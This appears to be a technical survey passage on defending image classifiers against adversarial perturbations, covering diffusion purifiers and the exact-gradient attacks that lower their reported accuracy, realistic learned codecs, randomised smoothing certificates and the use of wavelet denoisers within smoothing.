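A diffusion purifier adds noise to the image, and a network trained to recognise noise then removes it over several steps. The classifier receives only the result. The parameter ᾱ sets the amount of noise added. A smaller ᾱ means more noise, which hides more of the perturbation but also more of the picture.

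Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026), in *PurSAMERE*, give the formula for the best possible removal in a single step, in the sense of least squared error. For a noisy image y with noise level σ, it is

y + σ²∇log p_σ(y),

where p_σ is the probability density of noisy images. The gradient points towards more probable images, and a neural network learns it from examples. Wavelet shrinkage does a similar job with a far cruder model, which treats each coefficient separately. A network can also learn how coefficients go together, for instance that an edge usually continues into the next block.

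The noise alone does not hide a well-chosen perturbation. *MANI-Pure* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) runs purifiers on CIFAR-10 with ᾱ at about 0.90. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, as is usual in diffusion models, the noise has a standard deviation equivalent to about 43 grey levels. On the 0-to-1 scale, that is 0.17 in any one direction, whereas an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can move the image by 1.74, about ten times as far. The purifier therefore relies mostly on its learned model to remove the perturbation, and an attacker can look for perturbations that the model treats as part of the picture.

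### Better gradients, lower accuracy

Finding such perturbations requires gradients through the whole chain of denoising steps. Ordinary software stores every intermediate result to compute these gradients, and a long chain does not fit in memory, so early evaluations used approximations. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, store only the intermediate images and the random noise. They then work backwards through the chain, recomputing one step at a time and applying the chain rule. This gives the exact gradient and keeps graphics memory use constant however long the chain is, but takes about twice as long.

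They tested DiffPure, the best-known diffusion purifier, in front of a wide residual network on 510 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255.

| Attack on DiffPure | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| BPDA with the identity | 86.1% |
| Approximate gradients, as first published | 70.6% |
| DiffAttack, as rechecked by Du and colleagues | 61.6% |
| Exact gradients | 42.8% |

Accuracy without an attack was about 93%. The 42.8% figure comes from 510 images, so its margin of error is about ±4 points, far smaller than the gaps between the rows.

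Randomness also led to overestimates of attack strength. The DiffAttack paper originally reported 46.9% against this purifier. Du and colleagues argue that counting an attack as successful as soon as the purifier fails on one random run overstates the attack's strength, because the same image may be classified correctly on the next. They instead saved each attacked image, purified it 50 times and combined the results.

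Exact gradients reduced the accuracy of other purifiers even more. A version with discrete diffusion steps fell to 35.3%. A purifier that takes 1,500 small random steps towards more probable images fell from a published 54.9% under BPDA to 6.1% under exact gradients. On ImageNet at 4/255, DiffPure's accuracy was 22% with a ResNet-50, against a published 40.9%, and 34% with a larger network, against a published 44.4%. These tests used only 100 photographs.

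Even the small ResNet-18 with fast adversarial training has higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 than DiffPure. DiffPure's advantages are that it has high clean accuracy and can protect an existing classifier.

Keeping the purifier secret gives only limited protection. Wang and colleagues computed perturbations through a small diffusion model, and most of them survived JPEG compression. These perturbations also succeeded against DiffPure on 63.6% of photographs and against four newer diffusion purifiers on 58.0% to 91.2%. In the same study, attackers with full access to an adversarially trained network succeeded on at most 42%, although that attack took fewer steps.

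### Purifiers whose scores may still fall

Hoang and colleagues' purifier, PurSAMERE, removes the randomness by using the same noise samples every time. It searches near the input for an image that the diffusion model reconstructs well even after small changes. They argue that random purifiers owe much of their accuracy to noise that the attacker cannot predict. They quote results in which four such purifiers kept only 5% to 39% accuracy against attackers who knew the random numbers. Those attackers are stronger than usual, since a defender can legitimately keep fresh random numbers secret, but the results show how much these purifiers depend on that secrecy.

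PurSAMERE's accuracy was 84.6% on clean images and 67.9% at 8/255 under 200 steps of BPDA. The only attack through the purifier that Hoang and colleagues tried was BPDA with the purifier treated as the identity when computing gradients. Against DiffPure, that attack missed more than half of the images that exact gradients could break. It may also miss many against PurSAMERE, which likewise makes a long series of small changes guided by a neural network. An exact-gradient attack should be feasible because PurSAMERE takes only 232 steps, but until someone runs one, 67.9% is only an upper limit on its accuracy under attack.

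Other recent purifiers treat low and high frequencies differently, much as a wavelet denoiser treats coarse and fine scales differently. FreqPure, by Pei and colleagues, generates new high frequencies but copies the amplitudes of the low ones from the attacked image and keeps their phases close to that image's. MANI-Pure, by Huang and colleagues, adds a noise-injection method intended to put more noise into the weak frequencies, which are mostly high. With both methods combined in front of a large CLIP model, accuracy on 512 CIFAR-10 images was 94.1% without an attack, 91.0% under PGD, 92.2% under AutoAttack and 88.7% under BPDA.

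The tests behind these figures look too weak to establish a lead of about 20 points over every adversarially trained network. In the same experiment, DiffPure scored 85.6% under PGD, only one point below its clean accuracy and twice what Du and colleagues found with exact gradients. The classifiers differ, but that seems unlikely to explain the gap. Huang and colleagues used ten steps of PGD, averaging over ten random draws. AutoAttack, with 100 iterations and several methods, reduced MANI-Pure's accuracy less than this short PGD attack did, which is another sign that the attacks were not working properly.

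The design is also open to a familiar attack, which places the perturbation in the low frequencies that the purifier preserves. Its noise is meant to target chosen frequencies, but the method converts the frequency weights into a map over the pixels and multiplies independent noise by that map. Independent noise has the same expected energy at every frequency, even when its strength varies from pixel to pixel, so the map controls only where in the image the noise goes.

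### Why realistic image codecs are harder to attack

A learned codec is a neural network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, like a trained version of JPEG. Some codecs minimise the difference from the original and tend to blur fine texture. Others also learn to make the result look like a real photograph, for example by inventing leaves on a tree. Räber, Aczel and colleagues found in *Keep It Real* (2025) that this realism makes a codec harder to attack.

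One codec in their tests, CRDR, has an adjustable realism setting, which allows a direct comparison of low and high realism. The table gives a ResNet-50's accuracy on 5,000 ImageNet photographs under PGD with true gradients. Without an attack, accuracy was 46.1% at low realism and 62.0% at high realism.

| PGD steps | Low realism, 4/255 | High realism, 4/255 | Low realism, 8/255 | High realism, 8/255 |
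|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.2% | 36.1% | 8.6% | 24.4% |
| 50 | 9.4% | 23.3% | 3.1% | 10.9% |
| 100 | 8.2% | 20.8% | 2.4% | 8.9% |
| 400 | 7.7% | 19.2% | 1.5% | 6.5% |

Part of the advantage is the better clean accuracy. But realism seems to help beyond that, since after 400 steps at 4/255 the realistic version keeps 31% of its clean accuracy, against 17% for the other. Räber and colleagues suggest that realism helps because realistic output resembles the photographs that the classifier learned from, and because the invented detail covers up what remains of the perturbation.

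They also checked whether the codecs resist attacks only by hiding their gradients. An older codec, Hyperprior, seemed very robust, with 78.9% accuracy after 400 attack steps at 4/255. Replacing its gradients with random numbers gave about the same result, so the gradients had carried no useful information. When the attackers instead took gradients from a second network trained to imitate the codec, accuracy fell to 1%. Against the realistic codec CRDR, the imitation network's gradients were less effective than the true ones at this budget, which suggests that CRDR's own gradients are useful to an attacker.

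However, most of the paper's comparisons use only ten steps, which overstates the defence's robustness, as the table shows. The realistic codec roughly matches the older adversarially trained ResNet-50's 33.2% with ten steps, but falls 14 points below that figure with 400. Putting the codec in front of 11 leading adversarially trained networks lowered the accuracy of every one.

The finding is discouraging for wavelet shrinkage, which belongs with the low-realism codecs because it aims for a small squared error and smooths away texture. Realistic codecs have a practical advantage over diffusion purifiers in speed. CRDR processes 100 images in 1.5 seconds, while one diffusion purifier needs over an hour.

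### Randomised smoothing

Every robust accuracy so far is an upper limit that a better attack could lower. Randomised smoothing gives a lower limit instead. The defender adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and takes a vote. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved that if a noisy copy gets the winning label with probability p > ½, no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

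R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can change the winner. Here Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below a, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and a perturbation e moves the whole cloud by ‖e‖₂. Of all classifiers with the same p, the most fragile has a flat boundary at right angles to e, so the cloud moves straight towards it. The cloud's centre starts σΦ⁻¹(p) from that boundary, and the winning class loses its majority only when the centre crosses it. Other classifiers with the same p lose votes no faster, so the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p) holds for them too. With σ = 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale and p = 0.99, R is 1.16.

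The defender has to estimate p from a finite number of votes, so even if all 100,000 copies agree, p could be slightly below 1. If the defender allows a 0.1% chance of error, the largest radius they can certify from those votes is about 3.8σ.

To cover an l-infinity budget of ε, the certificate must reach a length of ε√N:

| Image | Values, N | Radius for 8/255 | Smallest σ, if all 100,000 votes agree |
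|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 1.74 | 116 grey levels |
| 224-by-224 colour photograph | 150,528 | 12.2 | 814 grey levels |

Pixel values span only 255 levels from black to white, although an image can remain recognisable under more noise than this suggests, because noise averages out over large areas. If an image has a 1/f² spectrum and a pixel standard deviation of 50, its typical Haar coefficients exceed the required noise only at the two coarsest levels. Together with the average brightness, these levels amount to a thumbnail of 4 by 4 pixels. This holds at any image size, because the required noise and the coarsest coefficients both grow in proportion to the image's width. Few classifiers could tell a cat from a dog in such a thumbnail, and even fewer could give the same answer in all 100,000 votes.

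Changing the noise distribution does not solve the problem. Avrim Blum and colleagues proved in 2020 that any noise that certifies an l-infinity budget of ε for every possible classifier must have a typical size that grows as ε√N at almost every pixel. Certificates that use special properties of a particular classifier could still avoid this growth, but a general method that treats the classifier as a black box cannot.

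The same formula applies to diffusion purifiers, because adding noise with σ = 0.17 and taking a vote over many random runs is a form of randomised smoothing, whatever the denoiser does afterwards. On CIFAR-10 the largest radius this can certify is about 0.65, or three grey levels per pixel. Resistance to larger perturbations depends on the particular denoiser and classifier, and only attacks can test it.

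### A wavelet denoiser for the defender's own noise

Ordinary classifiers do badly on very noisy images. Denoised smoothing, which Hadi Salman and colleagues proposed in 2020, therefore runs the noisy image through a denoiser before passing it to an existing classifier. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini, Florian Tramèr and colleagues used a diffusion model as the denoiser and certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet for perturbations of length up to 0.5. A perturbation of length 0.5, spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour image, changes each pixel by a third of a grey level.

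The noise added in randomised smoothing has every property that wavelet shrinkage requires. It is Gaussian and independent of the image, and the defender knows σ exactly, so an attacker cannot distort an estimate of it. Donoho's guarantees hold for any clean signal, and here the "clean" signal is the attacked image x + e, so the denoiser tries to recover the image with the perturbation still in it. The vote over noisy copies provides the protection, and the denoiser only helps the classifier give the same answer on more of those copies.

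A wavelet denoiser could clean the noisy images in randomised smoothing without weakening the proof. The formula for the certified radius R treats the denoiser and classifier together as one black box, so the proof holds even with the sudden jumps of hard thresholding. A wavelet denoiser could also save time, because the defender has to denoise up to 100,000 copies of each image and a Haar transform takes far less computation than running a large neural network.

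Accuracy is the likely problem. With σ = 64 grey levels, or 0.25 on a 0-to-1 scale, BayesShrink would delete nearly all level-1 coefficients and about four fifths of those at level 2 in the same model photograph. The largest radius would still be only 0.95, about 0.6 grey levels per pixel on a 224-by-224 image. A diffusion model can use learned patterns of objects and textures to restore more of the picture, so the votes should agree more often and the certified radius should be larger.

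Retraining the classifier on noisy images after wavelet denoising would narrow the gap. But a defender who can retrain could instead train on the noisy images directly, as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter did. Thresholding only removes information, so an ideal classifier would gain nothing from it. A wavelet step could still make learning easier for a small network or one with little training data.
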